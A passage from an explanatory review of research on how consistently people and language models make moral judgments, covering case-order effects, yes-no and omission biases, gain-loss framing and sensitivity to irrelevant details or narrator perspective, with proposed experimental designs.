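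The next experiments used teacups. In the new version of Switch, a toy train is about to break five cups, and a person can divert it so that it breaks only one. In the new version of Push, a toy truck is about to break the cups, and the person can stop it only by throwing a cup at it. In all, 311 people judged whether the person should act. They found diverting the train less acceptable after the throwing case (*d* = 0.45), and throwing a cup more acceptable after the train case (*d* = 0.27). The difference in acceptability between the cases did not change significantly with the order, so a researcher who looked only at that difference would have missed both effects.

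The teacup cases probably didn't upset many people very much, so a case-order effect doesn't seem to require strong emotion. Emotion may still play a part in the trolley cases, because the teacup effect lacked the asymmetry that the emotional explanation was meant to account for. The teacup results are also a problem for the causal explanation, since the cases have the same causal structure as Switch and Push and should have produced the same one-sided effect. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to causal paths when the thing sacrificed is an object, but they call the two-way effect a puzzle and want other researchers to replicate it.

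The order effect also depended on the question participants were asked. When a further 333 participants judged whether breaking the cup violated a household rule, the order had no detectable effect. But when the victims were people again and the rule was "do not kill", the gap between Switch and Push depended on the order. So asking about a rule does not always remove the effect, and a test that uses only one kind of question could easily overstate or understate how general the effect is.

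### When changing your mind is reasonable

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argued in the philosophy journal *Synthese* that a changed verdict might be a sign of learning rather than a fault. Reading Push could make someone notice that the man on the side track in Switch also dies because of what you do. If that is a good reason to reconsider Switch, a person who judges it more harshly after Push has learned something. Horne and Livengood call this an "updating effect" and reserve "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that researchers measure only after everyone has seen all the material.

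Probability theory supports the distinction. Suppose *H* is the claim that turning the trolley is permissible, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are whatever a person learns from the two cases. For someone who updates by the standard rules,

P(*H* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = P(*H* | *E*₂, *E*₁).

Such people may disagree halfway through, when they have seen different cases, but if they started with the same beliefs, they should agree once they have seen all the cases, unless the order itself is informative. In Horne and Livengood's example, seeing a face smile and then frown gives you different information from seeing it frown and then smile.

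Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything from two short trolley cases that would justify changing their views. He adds that they answered the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading all the cases, so the shift in their answers is a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's own definition. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't rely on guessing what the participants learned, but it applies only to the principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected the verdicts on Switch and Push as participants went through the cases, as in the experiments with students and teacups, so some of those changes could still be updating.

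Horne and Livengood also pointed out that order affects perception, which nobody proposes to give up as a source of knowledge. Schwitzgebel agrees that the existence of order effects proves little by itself. Their importance depends on how large and common they are, and he puts the shifts he and Cushman found at roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini questions the result on different grounds. Philosophers have taught and argued about these cases for years, so when asked about Switch again, they should simply remember what they think, whatever the order of the cases. Rini suggests that the effect arose because some philosophers had never settled on a view, or knew that their view wavered, in which case they would not have built theories on it. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment in 2015, philosophers who said they already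 had a stable opinion showed order effects just as large.

### What happens within a model's conversation

A model can show a case-order effect only when the cases appear in the same conversation. The software then includes the first case and the model's verdict on it in the prompt for the second case.

Earlier exchanges can change a model's answers considerably. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on cases in which two patients need the same kidney and differ in some way, such as whether one has damaged his health by smoking. The model had to give the kidney to one of them or choose between them at random. In the main experiment, it worked through all the versions of a story in a single conversation. The researchers then asked each question again in its own conversation. Models chose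 the random option in 83% of answers from the long conversations but in only 64% of those from the separate ones.

Ratings also differed between the two formats, by an average of 0.44 points on a five-point scale for questions about the patient's responsibility and 0.56 points on a seven-point scale for questions about fairness, responsibility and fault in another set of cases. No model's ratings moved in the same direction on every question. Of 130 comparisons, 72% were statistically significant, though Hosseini and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of answers in each comparison. They found that their main conclusions held in both formats.

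The kidney question appeared 18 times in each long conversation, with a different combination of habit and knowledge of the risks each time. A model that chose at random in the first story may have kept giving the same answer, which would raise the total. The comparison can't confirm this, because it shows only that the earlier exchanges as a whole made a difference. To measure a case-order effect, the researchers would have had to compare the same stories in opposite orders.

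Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, also found large differences between a single decision and a series. They adapted an experiment in which people can give up money to spare someone else electric shocks. When asked once what they would do, 11 older models kept an average of £0.36. When they decided trial by trial how much to spend, they kept an average of £7.28. GPT-4o kept nothing in the first format and £8.14 in the second, while two Qwen models kept nothing in either. The question also changed between formats, from "What would you choose to do?" to "How much do you choose to spend this trial?", which may account for some of the difference. This experiment did not reverse the order of any cases either.

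### An experiment that would measure the effect in models

A proper test would present the same pair of cases to a model in both orders, many times, each time in a new conversation. The researcher could also edit the text of a conversation before asking the next question, which allows variations that are impossible or impractical with people.

| What the model receives | What the researcher can learn |
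|---|---|
| Each case alone | The baseline verdict and how much it varies between runs |
| A then B, or B then A | The effect of order on each case |
| An unrelated question, then A or B | Whether any earlier exchange changes the verdict |
| The first case with no verdict, then the second | Whether the case has an effect without a verdict |
| The first case with the opposite verdict written in, then the second | Whether the model follows the recorded answer |
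| Both cases in either order, with verdicts requested only at the end | Whether order matters once the model has all the information |

The last row deals with Horne and Livengood's objection. If the two orders produce different verdicts at first but the same final verdicts, the difference may be reasonable updating. If the final verdicts differ, updating is a much less plausible explanation, because the model had received both cases in each condition.

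The rows with edited verdicts separate two explanations that are hard to tell apart in people. A model might condemn Switch after Push because Push changes how it treats the facts of Switch, or because it tends to repeat its previous answer, "wrong". To check whether the model is only repeating a word, the researcher can ask whether the first act is permissible and whether the second is wrong, so that the same moral verdict requires opposite answers. The researcher also needs to counterbalance the order in which the permitted answers appear, since that order could distort the result.

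The test should use many pairs, and they should be new, since a model could give the same verdict on Switch in both orders by recalling it. Forty pairs with 25 conversations in each order would take 2,000 conversations per model. If the effect varies between pairs as much as in the earlier example of framing effects, this sample would be large enough to detect a drop as large as the 16 points that Lanteri and colleagues found in people.

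## Asking the same question in different words

Instead of changing the order of the cases, an experimenter can keep the order fixed and change the wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an everyday example, in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. You could be asked whether you would leave the call to help her, or whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to the first question means staying and answering "no" to the second means leaving, so anyone who answers "no" to both has given incompatible verdicts on the same facts.

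### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on questions of this kind. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

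Two biases can distort the answers. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, typically because harm caused by acting seems worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Yes-no bias is a preference for one answer word, either "yes" or "no". To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary which option counts as inaction and, separately, whether choosing it means answering "yes" or "no". An adapted version of the roommate case can show how.

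| Situation | Question | Answer that means helping | Answer that means inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are already on the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Yes | No |
| You are already on the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes |
| You are with your roommate and the call hasn't started | Do you go and join the call? | No | No |
| You are with your roommate and the call hasn't started | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes |

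Someone who thinks helping matters more answers yes, no, no, yes. Someone who always prefers inaction answers no, yes, no, yes, and someone who just favours the word "no" answers no all four times.

The models in the first study usually endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas, and did so more often than people. 404 Media reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but an average of 99.25% of the time when it did not.

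According to Dolan, the models preferred inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. This doesn't fit well with the view, held by many philosophers, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A preference for inaction based on that view needn't be a mistake, but the view gives no reason to object to an action that breaks no rule and helps people.

The yes-no bias is harder to defend, because rewording the question changes neither the facts nor the available actions. In the second study, with 474 people, most of the models leaned towards "no" and so changed their decision when the question was reworded. The people didn't show this bias. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives the sample as 490 and names GPT-4o as an exception. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum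 where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and again found both biases in models. 404 Media puts the average gap between the two wordings at 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases. The first had only the initial training on large amounts of text. The second had the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. The third, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments instead. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Centaur's result suggests that further training does not in itself produce them. But all three versions belong to one family of models, and the comparison can't identify which step of chatbot training is responsible, because that training combines several.

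Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias on a larger set of 218 dilemmas. In one, a friend could euthanize a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will have it done. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop it. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias. Across eight models, its rate ranged from 6% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Within each family, the larger model had the lower rate.

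These rates call for some caution. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would give "no" twice in 25% of the dilemmas. The researchers also kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models' average rate was 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. A more serious problem is that inaction is always the "no" answer in this test, so a model with a strong preference for the word "no" would get a high score even if it had no preference for inaction.

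### What a "no" can mean

Rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings can reveal that something other than the moral verdict influences a model's answer, but not what that something is. If the question ends "answer yes or no", a model might answer "no" because it favors that word, favors the last option, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Reversing the question doesn't separate these tendencies, because all three still lead to "no".

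Huang (2026) separated these explanations in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* and in an enlarged version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The enlarged version covers 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Huang sent about 1.35 million prompts to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and tested most of the models at several reasoning settings. The main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

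### Measuring the stance without "yes" or "no"

Huang first measured each model's stance with ratings, so that the model didn't have to choose between answer words. In one prompt, the model rates how morally acceptable it is to make the sacrifice, from 0 ("totally unacceptable") to 10 ("totally acceptable"). In other prompts, it rates refusing on the same scale. The score is the rating for making the sacrifice minus the rating for refusing, divided by 10. A model that rates making the sacrifice at 3 and refusing at 8 therefore scores −0.5. A score of 1 means complete support for the sacrifice, and −1 means complete opposition.

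A model may also favor certain numbers, such as high ones. Huang therefore used 24 versions of the rating question. They vary the length of the scale (10 or 100 points), which end means approval, the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and whether the model rates the action or its alternative. A preference for high numbers cancels out because high numbers mean approval in half of the versions and disapproval in the other half.

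The model's stance on a dilemma is the average of its answers over these versions. The answers changed little with the form of the question. The typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, while each model's stances on different dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the 2 points available. For the median configuration, about 90% of the spread between versions came from differences between the versions themselves, and the rest came from chance variation between runs.

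### Reversing the question

The yes-no test uses two questions about each dilemma. One asks whether the model approves of the action, such as a sacrifice that saves more people than it harms, and the other asks whether it opposes it. Let *p*₊ be the share of answers that endorse the sacrifice when "yes" means endorsing it, and *p*₋ the share that endorse it when "no" does. Then

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 (the stance), and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋ (the bias).

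Suppose that a model endorses the sacrifice 30% of the time when "yes" means endorse and 80% of the time when "no" does. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model opposes the sacrifice, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it strongly supports it. The formulas give

*z* = 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1, and *b* = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5.

The model leans slightly towards the sacrifice and strongly towards answering "no". Counting the "yes" and "no" answers gives the same figure for the bias. The model answers "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and to the second 20% of the time, so on average 25% of its answers are "yes" and 75% are "no". The share of "yes" minus the share of "no" is −50 percentage points, or −0.5.

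A model that answers "no" every time has a bias of −1 and a stance of exactly 0. The stance is 0 because the answers contain no information about the dilemma, not because the model is perfectly balanced between the two sides. Researchers should therefore always report the bias along with the stance from such a test.

Huang next crossed the two questions with the two printed orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". If a model is drawn to the word "no", the bias has the same sign in both orders. If it is drawn to the last position, the bias changes sign when the order changes. The contributions are

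word = (*b* with "yes" first + *b* with "no" first) / 2,

position = (*b* with "yes" first − *b* with "no" first) / 2.

With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 in the usual order, meaning it answered "no" about 95% of the time. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" itself and −0.21 from its position. With "no" printed first, the bias would have been −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49, which is still a strong bias toward "no". These figures are based on incomplete data, because only 43% of the sets of four matching questions had a usable answer to all four.

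When Huang sent Sonnet 4.5 the same 920 questions again about two weeks later, its answers nevertheless matched 98.8% of the time. The model mostly answered "no", but it would have appeared highly consistent in a test that only repeated questions.

One objection is that "approve" and "oppose" are not true opposites, so someone who is undecided about a sacrifice could honestly answer "no" to both questions. Huang replies that the models do take sides when they answer in their own words. GPT-5.4-mini, with no reasoning, was also close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but showed almost no tendency to favour "no". Indecision alone therefore doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's answers, although it might contribute to them.

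### Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters

The −0.70 that Huang attributes to the word still combines the effect of the word "no" with the effect of the negative verdict, because the two always occur together in a yes-no question. To separate them, Huang had the model answer with letters. In one version "A" means yes and "B" means no, and in another the letters are swapped. Combining the two letter assignments with the two verbs and the two printed orders gives eight versions of each question.

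An answer scores +1 if its letter means yes and −1 if it means no. A consistent judge says yes to "approve" and no to "oppose", or the reverse, so the scores average zero over the eight versions. Any other average shows a bias toward yes or no. Averaging the same answers by letter or by printed order measures bias toward a letter or position.

Here are four configurations, all without reasoning:

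| Model | Bias in ordinary yes-no questions | Attachment to the affirmative verdict, with letters | Size of the pull towards one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.04 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | +0.22 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | +0.42 | 0.12 |

When letters replaced the words, the two Claude models no longer favoured the negative verdict, which suggests that they had mainly favoured the word "no". Sonnet 4.5 then strongly favoured one of the letters, whatever it stood for, but it had complete data for only 11 of the 18 dilemmas. With the numbers 1 and 2 as labels, which gave usable data on all 18, its attachment was −0.13, still much closer to zero than −0.70.

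OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern. It looked almost unbiased in the yes-no test, but when letters stood for the answers, it chose the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. Combined with its stance in the same test, this implies that it said it approved of the actions in about 57% of answers when asked about approval, and said it opposed them in about 85% when asked about opposition. It had the same tendency with numbers (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). The figures fit two explanations. A bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled the tendency to affirm in ordinary yes-no questions, or that tendency may appear only when the labels are not real words.

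The results also depend on how the question is reversed. Changing "approve" to "oppose" alters a single word, whereas Cheung and colleagues had recast the whole question. When Huang did the same, Luna's bias with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero, but a bias of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in its ordinary yes-no answers. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias barely changed, moving from −0.91 to −0.96. Its bias towards "no" therefore persists under both ways of reversing the question, while Luna's +0.42 applies only to the one-word change.

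The first version of Huang's study, which covered fewer models, concluded that no leading model showed an attachment to a verdict as such. Results from the newer models contradicted this. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, also showed an attachment of +0.26 with letters.

Oh and Demberg showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that labels can even change the apparent result when a model chooses between two courses of action. Huang tried 13 pairs of labels, including symbols and the words for yes and no in several languages, and found that labels generally had a stronger effect on the answers when they were closer to real words for yes and no. So letters are safer than words, but the researcher still has to swap them between the options.

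### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang's last method removes the labels. The model reads the dilemma and states in its own words the one course of action it would take. A second model then classifies the reply by which side the first model took, if any. This moves the risk of bias from the model under test to the classifier, so Huang used classifiers from two model families and compared them.

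Both classifiers labeled the same 97.5% of the 23,035 replies as committing to a course of action, and they never assigned a committed reply to opposite sides. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether a reply committed at all, which was also the main source of disagreement in Huang's own check of 120 difficult replies. Changing the order of the classifiers' options never reversed a recorded verdict. One classifier comes from a company whose models were also tested, so the classifiers are not fully independent.

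For the median configuration, the free-text verdicts correlated at .87 with the stances from the rating questions, and equally well with the stances from the yes-no questions after the biases had cancelled out. A given model therefore ranked the dilemmas in much the same order across three very different ways of asking. A correlation does not measure differences in overall level, so a model could still be more willing to make sacrifices in one format than in another.

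Agreement between methods also helps distinguish an unusual stance from a biased answer. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99, while the average for other leading models was −0.67. It rated the sacrifice acceptable whichever end of the scale stood for approval, and chose it in its free-text answers, so it evidently does disagree with the other models on this dilemma.

These results change the explanation of Cheung and colleagues' finding more than its practical importance. Someone who asks Sonnet 4.5 a yes-no question still gets a "no" nearly every time, and the model's more coherent answers in another format do little to help that person. The results imply that a yes-no question is a bad way to find out a model's moral stance. Asking for a course of action in free text is better, and also closer to how people ask for advice.

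### Why easy dilemmas hide the bias

A response-form bias can change a verdict only when the model is fairly undecided. Huang describes this with two further numbers. The first, *m*, measures how far the form of the question pushes the model, in the same units as its stance. The second, *s*, measures how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its stance changes. If *θ* is the stance from the rating questions,

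*p*₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* + *m*)/*s*)), and *p*₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *m*)/*s*)).

On a dilemma where its stance is 0, a model with *m* = −0.3 and *s* = 0.3 endorses the sacrifice 27% of the time when "yes" means endorse and 73% of the time when "no" does, a bias of −0.46. On a dilemma where its stance is 0.9, the figures are 88% and 98%, and the bias shrinks to −0.10. The form of the question shifts the model by the same amount in both cases, but the second dilemma is too one-sided for the shift to change many answers. A test made up of one-sided dilemmas would therefore make this model look robust.

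Huang found that near-zero biases in the panel had different explanations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on plenty of dilemmas, where a pull from the words could have shown up, but no such pull appeared. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fitted model suggests that Gemini has a pull towards the word "no" and an opposing pull towards the first option.

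When Huang tested the formula on Claude Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, it predicted the average effects reasonably well. The predicted average word effect was −0.44, and the observed value was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32. The formula did much worse on individual dilemmas, where predicted and observed word effects correlated at only .20. For position, assuming that the old average would apply to the new dilemmas worked better than the formula. The two numbers therefore help explain a small average bias, but they don't reliably predict what a model will do in a particular case.

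### Lives saved and lives lost

Rewording can also change how a question describes the outcomes without changing the answer options. In the disease case, one version gives the number of people saved and the other gives the number who die. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models that case and three similar ones about money, municipal equipment and land threatened by wildfire. In each, 600 units were at risk, and the model chose between keeping a third of them for certain and gambling on keeping them all. Each case had a gain version and a loss version.

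The researchers randomly put the safe option first or second on every run, so a preference for whichever option came first or second can't explain the difference between the wordings. In some conditions, models could first read two, three or four of seven information cards about the options. The percentages below combine the four cases, with 120 runs per wording.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap with no cards | Gap with four cards |
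|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |

Without cards, all six models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's answers in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, where the gap was 50 points. The gap was larger for four models and smaller for two. The comparison is loose because three of the four cases don't concern human lives, and people may reasonably take risks with equipment that they wouldn't take with lives. Four cases are also a small sample.

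For five of the six models, the gap was much smaller with four cards than with none. The added information itself may not be the cause, because most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, such as extra side effects or delays. They gave the model a new reason to choose the safe option under either wording. The format of the prompt also changed when cards became available. Some cards described outcomes as saved and others as lost, which may have weakened the original frame. GPT-4o-mini's gap was slightly larger with four cards, so extra information does not reliably reduce the effect of framing.

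Chandramouli and Gernand also gave 198 students the original four cases with the same cards. When students opened at most one card before deciding, the share of safe choices differed by 19 points between gain and loss wording. The students always saw two gain cases first and then two loss cases on other topics, so the order and the topics may have contributed to this difference. Comparing it with the models' gaps therefore isn't a reliable way to tell whether students or models are more easily swayed.

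None of the six models wrote out reasoning before choosing, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite an experiment by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were not sensitive to such frames. Current models that reason by default may therefore not show these gaps.

Gain and loss wording can affect advice as well as choices. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Chandramouli and Gernand gave seven models prompts about high-stakes decisions that worded the same odds differently, such as an "80% chance of success" or a "20% chance of not succeeding". They found that the wording changed the category of the recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Models mostly moved between a definite recommendation and an uncertain one; direct reversals were less common. A test that accepted only "yes" or "no" would have forced the uncertain responses into one of those two answers and could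 have made the effect look more dramatic.

### When a new description changes the facts

Other experiments reword the whole story. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote moral dilemmas to emphasise values that favoured the option a model had not chosen. This changed between 33% and 43% of the choices in three small models. Simply paraphrasing the dilemmas changed 12% to 14%. The paraphrases are a better baseline than the noise floor from identical prompts, because they include the instability that any rewording causes. Compared with that baseline, emphasising the values added about 20 to 30 percentage points.

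Two other changes had much smaller effects. In only one of the three models did describing consequences as immediate or long-term change more choices than paraphrasing did. In all three, making an option more vivid changed about as many choices as paraphrasing did. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 10% to 13% of choices that changed with the vivid versions would have looked like a framing effect.

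The value-laden versions less clearly describe the same facts. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, "a post with harmful ideology" is retold as "a post unsafe for people" and as "a contested idea raising an open debate". A human moderator could reasonably delete a post that fits the first description and keep one that fits the second, since being contested is different from being dangerous. The researchers had a model score how well each rewritten version preserved the facts, and the scores were high and agreed fairly well with human ratings. But whether "harmful" and "contested" can describe the same post is partly a moral question, so some of the changed verdicts may be sensible responses to a changed case. The disease case avoids this difficulty because anyone can check by subtraction that its two versions match.

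## Changing details that should not matter

An irrelevant-feature test changes one of the facts in a vignette. The experimenter has to argue that the changed detail should not affect the verdict, because they can't use arithmetic to show that the two versions are morally equivalent.

Showing that a detail is irrelevant is harder than running the test. If the verdicts differ by more than the noise floor, the detail had an effect, but the effect is an inconsistency only if the detail is irrelevant. Even a detail that doesn't matter in itself can be a clue to something that does. The colour of a man's jacket doesn't affect his right to live, but an orange jacket suggests that he works on the railway and knows its dangers. A judge who reacts to the jacket may be making a sensible guess about something the vignette leaves out.

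One partial remedy is to ask the judge separately whether the detail should count. People who say that race should make no difference, but whose verdicts change with race, have broken their own standard, whatever the experimenter thinks. The psychologist Eric Luis Uhlmann and his colleagues used names to vary race in a version of Push. They asked some people about sacrificing Tyrone Payton to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic, and others about sacrificing Chip Ellsworth III to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Political liberals were more willing to justify the sacrifice by the number of lives saved when the victim was Chip, whose name suggests a white man. More conservative participants showed no such difference. Few people would defend race as a reason for either verdict, but the two versions were not a strict matched pair, because the people rescued also changed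 and "Ellsworth III" suggests money as well as race.

### Judging yourself and judging Jim

In an actor-observer design, one group reads a case about "you" and another reads the same case about a stranger. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a well-known story in which a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. He offers a visiting botanist the "privilege" of shooting one of them, and will free the rest if the botanist does so. The botanist was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other, and participants judged whether the botanist was morally obligated to shoot. In a second experiment, the researchers asked philosophers whether the person in Switch may throw the switch, with that person being either "you" or "John". They compared the answers with those Nadelhoffer and Feltz had collected from undergraduates.

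| Question | Group | "Yes" about you | "Yes" about a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligated to shoot one villager? | 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Obligated to shoot one villager? | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The pronoun affected the two groups in opposite directions. The samples were small. If the 62 philosophers were split evenly between the versions, 36% and 9% amount to about 11 people and 3 people. These figures don't show how well actor-observer results replicate.

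Tobia and colleagues argue that the pronoun is irrelevant because hardly any moral theory permits or requires an act for you alone. They also consider the objection that the pronoun might signal a morally relevant difference, since philosophers may believe, for example, that they would act from better motives than Jim. They reply that anyone who raises this objection must show both that philosophers hold the belief and that it is true. That demand is fair if the issue is whether philosophers are reliable judges, but to defend their consistency it is enough to show that they hold the belief. A philosopher who wrongly thinks her motives are better than Jim's can judge the two cases differently without contradicting herself.

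The word "you" raises a further difficulty with a language model, because it may refer to an AI. A model could reasonably answer differently about itself than about John, on the grounds that a machine should leave some decisions to people. *ABHBench* (2026) makes this role explicit by telling the model that it is an android in a real situation. Rewriting the scenes in the third person changed the models' decisions about whether to shoot. Results about a stranger therefore don't show what a model would choose when the prompt makes it the agent, but the change is not necessarily a fault.

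### Small edits to everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts about everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three versions contained a trivial edit: a missing sentence, a changed detail such as the weather, or an extra, unimportant sentence. Two changed the point of view, and six added a remark meant to sway the judge.

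Four other models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each model three times on each original post, and counted a flip when its verdict on an altered version differed from its most common verdict in those runs. The self-disagreement column below gives the share of original posts on which the three runs did not all give the same verdict.

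| Model | Self-disagreement | Trivial edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Trivial edits probably did change some verdicts, though not many. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the edits did little more than noise would, which is slightly too generous to the models. Their self-disagreement figure counts a post if any of three runs differed, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of three. If a model's answers vary between two verdicts, noise measured the same way as the flip rate would be between a third and two thirds of the self-disagreement figure, or roughly 3% to 6% on average.

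Some of those edits may not have been trivial. At least three of the four models changed their verdict on a post about body image after Gemini removed the sentence giving the narrator's height and weight, but a reader could well think those facts matter. Two people checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19% and the other in 8%. Other changes in verdict are harder to justify, such as when at least three models changed theirs on a relationship conflict after Gemini added that the weather had been unusually warm.

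### Who is telling the story

Changing the point of view affected verdicts more than any other change to the posts. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the trivial edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

However, "point of view" only loosely describes what changed. One version retold the story in the third person, about "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other flipped 21.3%, although it stayed in the first person and only removed the references to Reddit from the story, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Both versions also used new instructions and new answer labels, which replaced "asshole" with "at fault" or "in the wrong". Those words differ in meaning, since someone can be at fault for a misunderstanding without having behaved like an asshole. Most of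 the effect may therefore be unrelated to who is narrating.

If a model's verdict changes with the narrator, one interpretation is that the verdict is unstable, because the conflict is the same in each version and a woman who describes her own quarrel should get the same answer as a friend who describes it for her. Another interpretation is that the narrator's identity is evidence. People telling their own side tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a sensible listener is more suspicious of them than of a neutral report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that even careful rewriting can alter how much intention or responsibility a text implies.

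The direction of the flips counts against this particular inference. A listener who distrusts self-serving accounts should blame the narrator less when a neutral voice tells the story. But when the rewritten versions changed whether the narrator was blamed, 1,852 verdicts moved towards blame and 1,254 away from it. These counts combine the third-person version with the first-person one, so they aren't conclusive. A better test would state in both versions that an independent witness had confirmed the account and that nothing was missing. If the verdicts still differed, suspicion about omitted facts could no longer explain the difference.

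More recent models seem to show little overall favouritism towards the narrator. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took posts from the same forum and rewrote them so that the narrator became "Person A". Each model answered both versions freely, and another model judged which answer assigned the narrator less fault. A pair scored 1 if the first-person answer was softer, 0 if the third-person answer was softer, and ½ if they agreed. If *a* is the share of pairs in which the first-person answer was softer and *b* the share in which the third-person answer was, the average score is

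½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

On 200 posts, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. The older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, meaning that the share of pairs in which its first-person answer was softer than its third-person answer was 12 percentage points larger than the share in which it was harsher. The score measures the net direction of these differences, so it doesn't show how often a model's verdicts change. A model that never changed its verdict would score 0.50, and so would one that became softer on a quarter of the posts and harsher on another quarter.

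Isley and colleagues also found that an instruction about tone could affect the verdicts. When they told Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, meaning more willing to acknowledge the other person's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The score stayed near 0.47 when the model gave its judgment first and then revised only the wording.

A model can also take a side because the prompt assigns it one. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) told GPT-4o to imagine being either the narrator of a dilemma or the narrator's opponent. Its average moral score was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent. This is a weaker sign of inconsistency than a flip caused by grammar, because a model that sides with the person it was told to play is following its instructions.

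### Remarks meant to sway the judge

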